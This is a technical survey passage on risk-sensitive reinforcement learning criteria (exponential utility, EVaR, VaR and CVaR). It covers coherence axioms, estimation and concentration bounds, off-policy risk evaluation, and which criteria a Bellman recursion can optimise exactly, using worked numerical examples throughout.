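With negative λ, the exponential grows rapidly as the return falls, so bad outcomes dominate the expectation. The logarithm and the division by λ convert the result back to the units of the return, so a guaranteed return of 50 scores 50. For λ close to 0, the score is approximately the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. At λ = −0.01, this approximation gives C a score of 65.5, close to the exact 64.4. For B it gives 9.1, while the exact score is −66.5, because the variance understates the effect of a rare large loss. Xia and Pan trace work on risk-sensitive MDPs back to this criterion, which Howard and Matheson studied in 1972. The criterion's structure permits a Bellman recursion.

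The parameter λ has no direct interpretation as a fraction of bad outcomes. Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, replaces it with a risk level:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log( E[exp(−βX)] / α ) }

This is the exponential-utility score with λ = −β, plus log(α)/β, at whichever β gives the highest total. It also has a definition by reweighting. Where CVaR limits each probability separately, EVaR limits the total change in the distribution. Hau and colleagues define it as the lowest mean over all distributions w with

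Σᵢ wᵢ log(wᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ log(1/α)

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Every reweighting that CVaR allows also satisfies this limit, because none of its ratios wᵢ/pᵢ exceeds 1/α. EVaR is therefore the minimum over a larger set and can't be higher than CVaR. For B at α = 0.1, EVaR is about −287, compared with a CVaR of −220.

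Distortion measures take a weighted average of all the quantiles:

∫₀¹ φ(u) q_u du

The weights φ(u) are non-negative and average to 1. The measure is spectral if the weights never increase as outcomes improve. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α for u up to α and zero above it gives CVaR. VaR is a limiting case that puts all the weight on one quantile and none on worse outcomes. A designer who finds CVaR too narrow can use a spectral measure that keeps some weight on good outcomes, such as half the mean plus half the CVaR.

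| Criterion | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 0.02 × variance | 50 | −167.5 | 46.1 | A |
| Probability of returning at least 60 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.8 | B |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.01 | 50 | −66.5 | 64.4 | C |
| EVaR, α = 0.1 | 50 | −287 | 0 | A |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.1 | 50 | −76 | 36 | A |

Several of these results depend on the strength of the risk aversion. The variance penalty favours C when c is below about 0.017, and exponential utility favours A when λ is below about −0.025. B comes first only under criteria that don't depend on the size of its loss.

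### Coherence

With so many candidates, it helps to ask which properties a measure of risk should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called a measure coherent if it has them all. For a score ρ, with higher being better, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount c to the return adds c to the score.
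- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. Risk is minus the score, so ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR satisfies all of them except subadditivity. Take two independent gambles, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise pays nothing. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0, because its probability of loss is below 0.05. The probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is more than 0.05, so the two together have a VaR of −100. Similarly, if an agent does two independent jobs in one episode, a designer who checks each job separately could find no risk at the 5% level and miss the risk in the episode as a whole.

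In this case, CVaR gives the pair a better score than the sum of the separate scores, as one would hope. Each gamble has a CVaR of 0.04 × (−100) / 0.05 = −80, so the separate scores add up to −160. Both gambles lose with probability 0.0016, and outcomes with a single loss fill the remaining 0.0484 of the tail, so the pair has a CVaR of −103.2.

Acerbi and Tasche give a short argument for why this always works for a sample of cases. Suppose n episodes each record X and Y, and consider the w episodes with the lowest totals X + Y. Their X values add up to at least the sum of the w lowest X values in the sample, and the same goes for Y. The average of the w lowest totals is therefore at least the average of the w lowest X values plus the average of the w lowest Y values.

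The mean, EVaR and spectral measures are coherent too. Acerbi and Tasche cite Kusuoka's result that CVaR is the main building block of every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution. The variance penalty isn't monotone, as the example with the occasional 150 showed. Threshold probability isn't translation invariant, since adding 10 to every return can't add 10 to a probability. Exponential utility is neither homogeneous nor subadditive. For example, at λ = −0.01, doubling every return of C raises its score from 64.4 to 110.2, which is less than double.

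Whether such a failure is a defect depends on the task. If twice the loss does more than twice the damage, a designer may prefer a score that isn't homogeneous. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) refuse to call an incoherent measure a risk measure, and compare measuring risk with one to measuring temperature with a barometer. They would consider other sets of axioms, but none that permits violations of subadditivity. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, survey the large theory based on the 1999 axioms and note its strong links with the theory of preferences under uncertainty.

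Acerbi and Tasche's practical arguments for subadditivity concern banks. If a regulator sets capital for each branch according to that branch's own risk, subadditivity ensures that the total is enough for the whole bank. Together with homogeneity, it also makes risk a convex function of the portfolio, so any local minimum an optimiser finds is a global minimum.

The argument from convexity doesn't carry over directly to policies. An investor who splits her money equally between two assets receives the average of their payoffs in every outcome, whereas an agent that tosses a coin between two policies receives the return of one or the other. If A and C were assets, the equal split would pay 25 or 70, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 25, the average of their separate CVaRs. Tossing a coin between them as policies gives a return of 0 with probability 0.1, so its CVaR at the same α is 0.

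### The defence of VaR and its use in banking

VaR's critics acknowledge its strengths. Acerbi and Tasche list simplicity and wide applicability among its "formidable advantages", and Xia and Pan mention its intuitive interpretation. A VaR of 100 at α = 0.1 means that the return is at least 100 in at least 90% of episodes, which an engineer or manager can use directly. CVaR is the average return over the worst 10% of episodes and gives no such guarantee about a single episode.

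VaR is also robust to extreme values. Suppose a designer has 1,000 recorded episodes and uses α = 0.05, so the tail contains 50 of them. If the worst return changes from −300 to −30,000, the VaR stays the same and the CVaR falls by 594. VaR's insensitivity is an advantage if the −30,000 is a recording error or an artefact of the simulator, but a serious fault if it is a real accident. VaR also exists for every distribution at α between 0 and 1, whereas CVaR requires a finite average loss. But VaR can be sensitive to small changes in probability, as when B's VaR dropped by 400 points after a small rise in the probability of loss.

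Backtesting, which compares past risk forecasts with what then happened, is simple for VaR. If a bank's daily forecasts at α = 0.01 are right and its returns are continuous, returns should fall below the forecast on about 2.5 of the next 250 days, and a supervisor only has to count those days. Checking a CVaR forecast means comparing the sizes of the losses in the tail, and at the same α there would be only two or three of them.

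These advantages helped VaR become the standard measure in finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, a 1999 talk that shares its title with the paper he co-wrote, Heath called VaR the principal tool for measuring risk but warned that it can discourage diversification. The two gambles illustrate this, since half a share in each has a VaR of −50 and a full share in either has a VaR of 0. Two years later, Acerbi and Tasche wrote that essentially all banks and regulators had adopted VaR as best practice, and that they knew of no risk-management textbook that mentioned its lack of coherence. They blamed the lack of an equally practical coherent measure, and argued that a bank could switch its VaR system to expected shortfall with almost no extra computation.

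The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, eventually switched from VaR to expected shortfall. Its 1996 rules allowed banks to base their capital for market risk on VaR at α = 0.01. Its 2019 standard uses expected shortfall at α = 0.025 instead, and Hau and colleagues cite that standard when they describe measures such as CVaR as gold standards in banking regulation. For a normal distribution the change makes almost no difference, because the VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean and the expected shortfall 2.34. The change matters when large losses are more common than under a normal distribution. The Committee kept VaR for backtesting, so banks now calculate both.

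## Estimating a tail criterion from recorded episodes

The scores in the previous section came from known probabilities. Usually a designer has only the returns from episodes the policy has already played, and has to estimate VaR or CVaR from those.

### Sorting the returns

Both estimates use the returns from n recorded episodes, sorted from lowest to highest. The VaR estimate at level α is the return in position nα (rounded up to a whole number). The CVaR estimate is the average of the lowest nα returns. If nα isn't whole, the last one has a weight equal to the fractional part of nα. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the VaR estimate is the 50th lowest return and the CVaR estimate is the average of the lowest 50.

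The maximisation formula for CVaR gives the same estimate when a sample average replaces the expectation. Because z is chosen to maximise the formula on this particular sample, the estimate is too high on average. Policy B, which returns −300 with probability 0.08 and 100 otherwise, has a CVaR of −220 at α = 0.1. With ten episodes, the estimate is the lowest return. In 43% of experiments no loss occurs and the estimate is 100. Over all experiments, the estimates average −126. The bias shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

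### How precise the estimates are

If the returns have a density f, and q is the true quantile, the variance of the estimated quantile in a large sample is approximately

α(1 − α) / (n f(q)²)

Each return falls below q with probability α, so the fraction of the sample below q has variance α(1 − α)/n. Dividing an error in probability by the density at q converts it into an error in return, because the density is the rate at which cumulative probability rises with the return. If few returns fall near q, the cumulative curve is almost flat there, so a small error in probability causes a large error in the estimate. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) shows the same dependence on density in finite samples. The estimate misses by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2ncε²), where c depends on the density near the quantile.

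For 1,000 episodes whose returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, the standard error at α = 0.05 is about 6.7 for VaR and 7.8 for CVaR, while that of the mean is 3.2. Estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about six times as many episodes.

Gaps in the return distribution cause larger errors. B's return is never between −300 and 100, so its estimated VaR is always either −300 or 100. The true VaR at α = 0.1 is 100, but the estimate is −300 in about 28% of experiments with 100 episodes and about 1% of experiments with 1,000.

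### A bound on VaR that needs no assumptions

The lowest of n independent returns can serve as a lower confidence bound on VaR, whatever the distribution. Let q be the true VaR. Each return is above q with probability at most 1 − α, so all n are above it with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. In every other case the lowest return is at or below q, as a lower bound should be. For 95% confidence, n therefore has to satisfy

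(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

At α = 0.05, 58 episodes just miss this, since 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051, and 59 are enough. At α = 0.001 it takes 2,995.

Engineers call this Wilks' formula. Porter's *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the formula's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and fit with existing regulation.

The lowest return may be far below the VaR. A tester with more episodes can use a less extreme return instead. Using the second most extreme result requires 93 runs, according to the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis. With 1,000 episodes, the 39th lowest return is a 95% lower bound on VaR at α = 0.05.

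The guarantee covers a policy that the designer chose before the test. If she tests 20 policies for 59 episodes each, the probability that at least one bound is too high can reach 63%, and picking the policy with the best bound favours policies whose bounds are too high. Running 117 episodes with each policy restores 95% confidence that none of the 20 bounds is too high.

### Bounds on CVaR

CVaR has no equally general bound. A disaster with probability one in a million will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 episodes, but if there is no limit to how bad it can be, it can make the CVaR arbitrarily low. A bound therefore needs either a lowest possible return or an assumption about how quickly extreme losses become less likely as they get larger.

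Suppose that no return can be below a. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the true cumulative probability can exceed the observed one. For δ up to 0.5, the excess is at most

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

at every return simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst distribution consistent with this takes probability ε from the top of the sample and places it at a. Its CVaR is a lower bound on the true one:

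L = (1/α) [ εa + ∫₀^(α−ε) q̂_u du ]

where q̂_u is the u-quantile of the sample. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived this kind of bound.

For 1,000 episodes, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.039. Imagined returns of a then make up 77% of the tail, and the lowest 11 or so recorded returns make up the rest. If a is −1,000 and those 11 average −400, the bound is about −864. The imagined share falls to 8% with 100,000 episodes. With fewer than 600, imagined returns fill the whole tail, so the bound is a.

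Brown's earlier inequality requires returns to have a continuous distribution and both a lower and an upper limit. The pessimistic bound above requires only the lower limit. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) clarified this after the original paper named the wrong limit. As α shrinks, Brown's margin of error grows more slowly than the pessimistic bound's, in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α, so neither bound is always tighter.

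Kolla and colleagues replace the limit on returns with an assumption that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal or exponential distribution. In terms of returns, their CVaR result limits only the probability that the estimate is too pessimistic, while a designer worried about safety needs to limit the probability that it is too optimistic. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavier tails, using an estimator that truncates extreme values.

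*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives bounds for episodes that come from an approximate simulator, given a limit on how much the sampled distribution differs from the true one. If the two cumulative curves differ by at most d, for instance, one can add d to ε in the bound above. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies such bounds to tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

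### Choosing which transitions to sample

Complete episodes are an inefficient way to study rare failures, because most of them never reach the states where failures begin. If a simulator can restart from any state, a tester can sample individual transitions, use them to fit a model of the return distribution, and calculate the CVaR from the model.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed sampling budget among state–action pairs. The method first uses a small part of the budget evenly across the pairs, then calculates from the resulting model how much a single observation from each pair would shift the CVaR estimate. Pairs where this effect varies most from one observation to the next get the largest shares of the remaining budget.

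In one example, an agent takes a single action, chosen at random from ten. The first action returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 otherwise, and each of the other nine returns 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have the same mean and variance, so a tester estimating the mean would sample them equally. But at α = 0.1, the VaR of the agent's return is 1/3, and only the first action can return less than that. Taking almost all samples from the first action reduces the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate to about a tenth of its value under equal sampling.

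On CliffWalking, a grid task with a cliff along one edge, the method had 76% lower mean squared error than sampling complete episodes with the same number of transitions. It can fail if the first round of samples misses a rare outcome, because it then takes too few samples of the pair that leads to that outcome. In simulated workflows where a language model repeatedly reviews its own answers, it did worse than sampling evenly for two of six models. A version that also gives weight to frequently visited pairs corrected this. These experiments drew on fixed distributions of responses, so they don't measure the cost of querying live models.

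Bourigault and colleagues also identify a case where CVaR needs no special treatment. If the return falls short of its maximum possible value x* with probability below α, then

CVaR_α(X) = ( E[X] − (1 − α)x* ) / α

For B at α = 0.1 this gives (68 − 90)/0.1 = −220, as before. Policies that meet this condition with the same x* rank the same by CVaR as by mean. In tests on financial questions, where errors were often this rare, allocating samples to estimate the mean worked as well or better.

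### Pinball loss and elicitability

Sorting requires all the returns at once. Quantile regression can update an estimate after each episode, or train a neural network to predict a separate quantile for each state. It uses the pinball loss, an asymmetric absolute error. For a guess y and a return x, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, define it as

max( α(x − y), (1 − α)(y − x) )

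At α = 0.05, the loss for an estimate y is 0.05 for each unit that y is below the observed return X and 0.95 for each unit that it is above. As y increases, the expected loss changes at a rate of P(X < y) − α, so it falls until the probability of a return below y reaches α. The learning rule for this loss raises y by 0.05η after a return above it and lowers y by 0.95η after a return below it, where η is the step size.

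A summary of a distribution is elicitable if some loss function has an expected value that only that summary minimizes. Squared error elicits the mean, and the pinball loss elicits a quantile if it is unique. The quantile is not unique for B at α = 0.08, where every guess from −300 to 100 has the same expected pinball loss. VaR is the upper end of that range, so Hau and colleagues warn that quantile regression may underestimate it.

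CVaR isn't elicitable. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) outlines the reason, which Gneiting proved. If a guess minimises the expected loss under each of two distributions, it also does so under any mixture of them, because the mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the other two. So if two policies have the same elicitable score, choosing between them by coin toss gives that score too. CVaR can change, though. Suppose one policy always returns 0 and another returns −10 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1, both have a CVaR of 0. A fair coin toss between them returns −10 with probability 0.025 and 0 with probability 0.5, so its CVaR is −2.5.

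The solution is to estimate VaR alongside CVaR. Once the estimated VaR, v, is fixed, the average of v − (v − x)⁺/α over returns x is an ordinary mean, which can be estimated by minimising squared error. An error in v can only push this mean below the true CVaR, because the true VaR maximises the mean. The sorted estimate is biased upward because it uses the same returns to choose v and to take the average.

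Fissler and Ziegel found loss functions that elicit VaR and CVaR in a single step. *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2017) uses them to predict both from other variables. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) uses them for backtesting, by checking whether one forecaster's average loss is significantly lower than another's. That comparison judges each forecaster's VaR and CVaR forecasts together, so, as *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues, it gives no reliable way to judge a CVaR forecast by itself.

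### Evaluating a policy with another policy's data

Running an untested policy may be too dangerous, as with a new rule for dosing insulin. Off-policy evaluation estimates the score of a policy π from episodes that another policy, β, has already produced. Each episode gets an importance weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

which is its probability under π divided by its probability under β. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, so nobody needs to know them. Averaging the weighted returns gives an estimate of the mean under π, but doesn't provide a quantile.

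Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weights to the cumulative distribution instead:

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ 1(Gᵢ ≤ x)

where Gᵢ is the return of episode i. VaR, CVaR and other summaries then follow from F̂. Suppose that β begins each episode by choosing to act like A, which always returns 50, with probability 0.9 and like B with probability 0.1. To evaluate B, the tester gives B's episodes a weight of 10 and A's a weight of 0. Among 1,000 episodes, about eight will end in B's loss of 300, which gives an estimated probability of 8 × 10/1,000 = 0.08. Two more losses, well within the range of chance, would raise this to 0.1 and drop the estimated VaR at α = 0.1 from 100 to −300.

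Long episodes make this much worse, because the weights multiply. If β picks one of two actions at random for 20 steps and π always takes a particular one, only about one episode in a million matches π throughout. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their method also requires knowing the probability with which β chose each action, and β must have some chance of taking any action that π might take.

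One way to obtain confidence bounds is to place bounds around the estimated cumulative distribution F̂ at several returns, then fill in the rest using the fact that a cumulative probability never decreases. The worst distribution within this band gives a lower bound on any chosen score, and all such bounds hold simultaneously. In tests that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, the bounds for CVaR and variance needed more data to tighten than those for the median. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were much tighter but offer no guarantee.

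*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers tasks with a single decision. Its guarantees apply to every score that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest error in the distribution function. For CVaR, with returns between a and b, that multiple is (b − a)/α. VaR has no such multiple, as B's jump of 400 points shows. The paper also combines importance weights with a learned model of the returns, which lowers the variance because the weights only have to correct the model's errors. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends this to tasks with many steps, where the lower variance matters more.

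More recent work tries to use less data or make fewer assumptions about it. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train a network to predict the whole quantile curve. They report that this takes no more samples than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. An error in the estimated distribution can still grow by a factor of up to (b − a)/α in the CVaR, so small risk levels still require a lot of data. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves bounds on the distribution function that hold even when the importance weights are unbounded, but only for single decisions.

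### CVaR as a measure of training reliability

The same estimators can describe a training algorithm as well as a finished policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies CVaR to four quantities: the change in performance from one evaluation to the next during training, the drop from the best performance so far, the final performance of repeated training runs, and the performance of a trained policy over repeated trials. It pairs CVaR with the interquartile range, which measures spread but ignores the tails.

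On simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task, the actor-critic algorithms SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, the best of the algorithms tested. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure of reliability during training, but both ranked relatively poorly for reliability after training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had significantly higher median performance than IQN, an algorithm that learns the return distribution, but IQN did better on many reliability measures.

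The Atari data included only five runs per game, so for any α up to 0.2 the CVaR across runs equals the worst run's value. These rankings also describe particular implementations from before 2020, but later papers still use the measures. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined them with measures specific to epidemic control, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) used them to study how the choice of reward function affects the reliability of training.

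## Exponential utility and the limits of the Bellman recursion

To choose among a few finished policies, it is enough to estimate each one's score. Searching all possible policies usually requires a backward recursion, which most alternatives to the mean lack. Exponential utility, (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], has one that is almost as simple as the mean's.

### The exponential recursion

Take an undiscounted task with a fixed number of steps. The return is the reward now plus the return from the next step onwards, r + G₁, and the exponential turns this sum into a product:

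exp(λ(r + G₁)) = exp(λr) × exp(λG₁)

If the state and action determine the reward, exp(λr) is a constant and comes out of the expectation. What remains is an average of exp(λG₁) over the possible next states, which needs only one number from each of them. Let Vₖ(s) be the best score with k steps left, and V₀(s) = 0. Then

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(λVₖ₋₁(s′)) ]

Marthe and colleagues credit this recursion to Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper. If the reward is also random, its exponential utility replaces R(s, a).

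When λ is negative, a high score means a low expected exponential. The expected exponential at s is a weighted average of those at the next states, so lowering it at any next state cannot raise it at s. The agent can therefore choose its action in each state without considering what might have happened elsewhere, which is why the maximum can go inside the recursion.

At λ = −0.01, policy C (90 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0) scores 64.4 and beats policy A, which always returns 50. At λ = −0.03, C's score falls to 45.7, so A wins. The same change in λ lowers the score of policy B, which occasionally loses 300, from −66.5 to −215.8. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent chooses between A and C or ends with a return of 0. At λ = −0.03, the recursion picks A and gives the starting state a score of 16.4, compared with a mean return of 25.

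The size of λ determines how much more heavily bad outcomes count. If two outcomes are equally likely and one is 100 points lower, the lower one has 2.7 times the weight at λ = −0.01 and 20 times the weight at λ = −0.03. As λ falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest possible return.

For a normally distributed return, approximating the score by the mean plus λ/2 times the variance is exact. (The formula in Marthe and colleagues' paper leaves out the 2.) With λ = −0.01 and a standard deviation of 100, the score is 50 below the mean, which is the 31% quantile. With a standard deviation of 200, it is 200 below the mean, which is the 16% quantile. So a given λ doesn't correspond to a fixed risk level α.

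Ordinary Q-learning averages the sampled values of r + max Q, which gives the mean. Borkar's version averages their exponentials instead:

Qₖ(s, a) ← (1/λ) log [ (1 − η) exp(λQₖ(s, a)) + η exp(λ(r + maxₐ′ Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′))) ]

Suppose the current estimate is 100, the next sample is −300, η = 0.08 and λ = −0.01. Ordinary Q-learning lowers the estimate to 68, and Borkar's update lowers it to −66.5. These equal B's mean and exponential utility, because both updates give the old estimate a weight of 0.92 and the new sample a weight of 0.08. If the following sample is 100 again, Borkar's estimate rises only to −59.8. One bad sample can therefore dominate the estimate for a long time unless η is small.

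### Independence and translation

Marthe and colleagues asked which other criteria a backward recursion can maximise exactly. They considered the version that keeps the most information. It stores the whole return distribution for every state, picks the action whose distribution has the best score, and passes that distribution back. If this version can't maximise a criterion exactly, a recursion that stores less can't either.

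A criterion that the Bellman recursion can optimize must have the same translation and independence properties as the mean. Translation means that adding the same constant to every outcome of two distributions doesn't change their ranking. The recursion needs this property when it adds the current reward, because otherwise the best action could depend on the rewards already collected. It also averages over next states, which requires independence, meaning that mixing a third distribution into both in the same proportion doesn't reverse their ranking. Without independence, the best action in one state could depend on what might have happened in another.

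Value-at-risk fails independence. Suppose that the agent can choose between A and B with probability 0.6 and must follow C with probability 0.4. At α = 0.1, B has a VaR of 100 and A has a VaR of 50, so the recursion picks B. The episode then returns −300 with probability 0.048 and 0 with probability 0.08. These probabilities sum to 0.128, which exceeds 0.1, so the VaR of the episode is 0. If the agent picks A instead, only the 0.08 probability of returning 0 remains, and the VaR is 50.

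CVaR fails too. At α = 0.1, A has a CVaR of 50 and C has a CVaR of 0. Suppose the agent faces a choice between A and C with probability 0.2 and otherwise receives 100. The CVaR of the whole episode is then 50 if the agent chooses A and 54 if it chooses C. The choice arises in 20% of episodes and CVaR averages the worst 10%, so the episode's CVaR depends on the worst half of C's outcomes rather than the worst tenth.

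Threshold probability, by contrast, satisfies independence, because a mixture's probability of reaching a target is the weighted average of the separate probabilities. But it fails translation. With a target of 60, B succeeds with probability 0.92 and A never does. If the agent has already collected 20, A always succeeds and B still succeeds with probability 0.92.

| Criterion | Independence | Translation |
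|---|---|---|
| Mean | holds | holds |
| Exponential utility | holds | holds |
| Threshold probability | holds | fails |
| VaR | fails | holds |
| CVaR | fails | holds |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | fails | holds |

The last row is a case where evaluation is easy and optimisation isn't. For a fixed policy, the mean of the squared return follows from

E[(r + G₁)²] = r² + 2r E[G₁] + E[G₁²]

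so two numbers per state are enough to calculate the variance exactly, as Sobel showed in 1982. Yet with a penalty of 0.02 times the variance, A beats C by 50 to 46.1 in isolation, while C wins by 69.1 to 62.5 if the agent faces this choice only half the time and otherwise receives 100. The recursion can score any given policy by this criterion but can't be trusted to find the best one.

### The theorem

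In their main theorem, Marthe and colleagues prove that the mean and exponential utilities are the only continuous criteria that the recursion can maximise exactly. A criterion is continuous if small changes in the return distribution, measured by the average distance between quantiles, cause only small changes in the score. Criteria that always rank policies identically count as the same.

The proof first turns any violation of either property into a small MDP in which the recursion picks the wrong action, as in the examples above. It then applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern expected utility theorem, which implies that a continuous criterion with the independence property ranks distributions by the mean of some function f of the return. The remaining question is which functions f also satisfy translation.

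Let φ(h) be the certain return that is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between 0 and h. If x is added to every outcome, translation requires the two to remain equally good:

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

This has to hold for every x. Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x)

The ratio of f″ to f′ is therefore the same at every x. If it is zero, f is a straight line and the criterion is the mean. Otherwise f is an exponential, up to scaling and an added constant, and the ratio is λ. In economic terms, the agent's aversion to a given gamble can't depend on how much it already has.

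The theorem covers CVaR, which is continuous. VaR is not continuous, but the independence requirement applies to discontinuous criteria too, so the recursion also fails for VaR.

This result also limits what distributional reinforcement learning can do. An algorithm can learn every return distribution perfectly and still choose badly if it picks the action with the best CVaR in each state. Marthe and colleagues note that such algorithms sometimes achieve a higher mean return or learn faster, perhaps because changing the criterion changes how they explore.

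The theorem assumes that the recursion runs on the original states, so it doesn't rule out exact optimisation by other means. Adding the reward collected so far to the state can make a recursion work for VaR or CVaR, though this takes more computation. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that adjust a policy directly. Whether a rational agent should satisfy independence is a separate question.

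### Discounted returns

Discounting breaks the exponential recursion. The return is now r + γG₁, so

exp(λ(r + γG₁)) = exp(λr) × exp(λγG₁)

The score at λ depends on the next state's score at λγ, which is a different criterion. After h steps the parameter is λγʰ. Marthe and colleagues cite a 1987 method by Chung and Sobel that adjusts the parameter this way at each step, but the resulting policy depends on time. With λ = −0.03 and γ = 0.9, an agent choosing between A and C takes A at the start or after one step, but takes C after two steps, when the parameter is −0.0243. The same gamble adds less risk later because discounting has shrunk its contribution to the total.

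An alternative is to keep λ fixed, as Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, do, following a 1975 formulation by Porteus:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(λγ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

This recursion has a unique solution, and each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The resulting policy is stationary.

In the example, γ = 0.9 and λ is about −0.11. A safe action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives −10 per step forever. Under the mean, the risky action is worth 0.917 and the safe one 0.826. Under the recursion, the risky action scores −47.59 and the safe one 0, so the agent always chooses the safe action.

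Thoppe and colleagues claim that this solution equals the exponential utility of the discounted return, but a small example contradicts this. Let λ = −1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose the agent loses either 1 or nothing, with equal probability, two steps from now. The exponential utility of the discounted return is −0.133, but the recursion gives −0.140. The two criteria can also rank options differently. A guaranteed loss of 0.55 at the same time scores −0.1375 under both, so it ranks below the gamble under the exponential utility and above it under the recursion.

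The recursion maximises a nested criterion, which applies a risk measure at every step to the value of what follows. A designer may want this, since it gives a stable attitude to risk and a stationary policy. In the example with the safe and risky actions, an agent that instead maximised the exponential utility of the discounted return would choose the safe action at first and switch to the risky one once λγʰ was close enough to zero.

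Thoppe and colleagues prove that two learning algorithms converge to the recursion's solution. The recursion takes the logarithm of an expectation, so the logarithm of a single sample is a biased estimate. The first algorithm updates an estimate of the expectation quickly and moves the Q-values toward its logarithm more slowly. If the learner can sample every state and action independently, this algorithm's error shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√n after n updates. The second algorithm learns exp(λQ) directly and needs only one estimate for each state and action, but they establish its convergence rate only in a one-dimensional case.

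### Long-run averages

For tasks that never end, one can divide the exponential utility of the undiscounted return over T steps by T and let T grow. The best long-run score g then satisfies

g + h(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(λh(s′)) ]

This is the equation for gain and bias with exponential utility in place of the mean. It has no discount factor, so λ stays constant and a stationary policy is enough, provided that under every stationary policy the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

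In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) treat this as an eigenvalue problem. Writing W(s) = exp(λh(s)) turns the equation into one where the right-hand operation multiplies W by the constant exp(λg). Power iteration finds such a W by applying the operation to a guess, rescaling the result and repeating. A learning agent can only estimate each application from samples, so every round adds noise. They prove that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², with constants that depend on the problem, even when all the samples come from one uninterrupted run. They describe this as the first finite-time guarantee for model-free learning with this criterion.

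Exponential utility is also connected to robustness. For negative λ, the long-run score equals the lowest value that an opponent could force by altering the transition probabilities, where the value is the average reward plus a penalty for the alterations. The penalty per step is 1/|λ| times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities. A more negative λ reduces the penalty, so the agent prepares for larger errors in its model.

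### Overflow and vanishing gradients

In standard double precision, exp(x) overflows when x is above about 709 and becomes zero when x is below about −745, so a return of 1,000 is out of range at λ = 1 or λ = −1. A planner that knows the model can avoid this by subtracting the largest exponent before adding the terms. The problem is harder to avoid with a neural network trained on samples, because its gradients also contain the exponentials.

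Granados and Pacheco (2026) demonstrate this in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* using CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The task is deterministic, so λ shouldn't affect which policy is best. They trained networks to predict exp(λQ) with λ set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The values and gradients almost vanished when λ was negative and became orders of magnitude too large when it was positive. Only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy.

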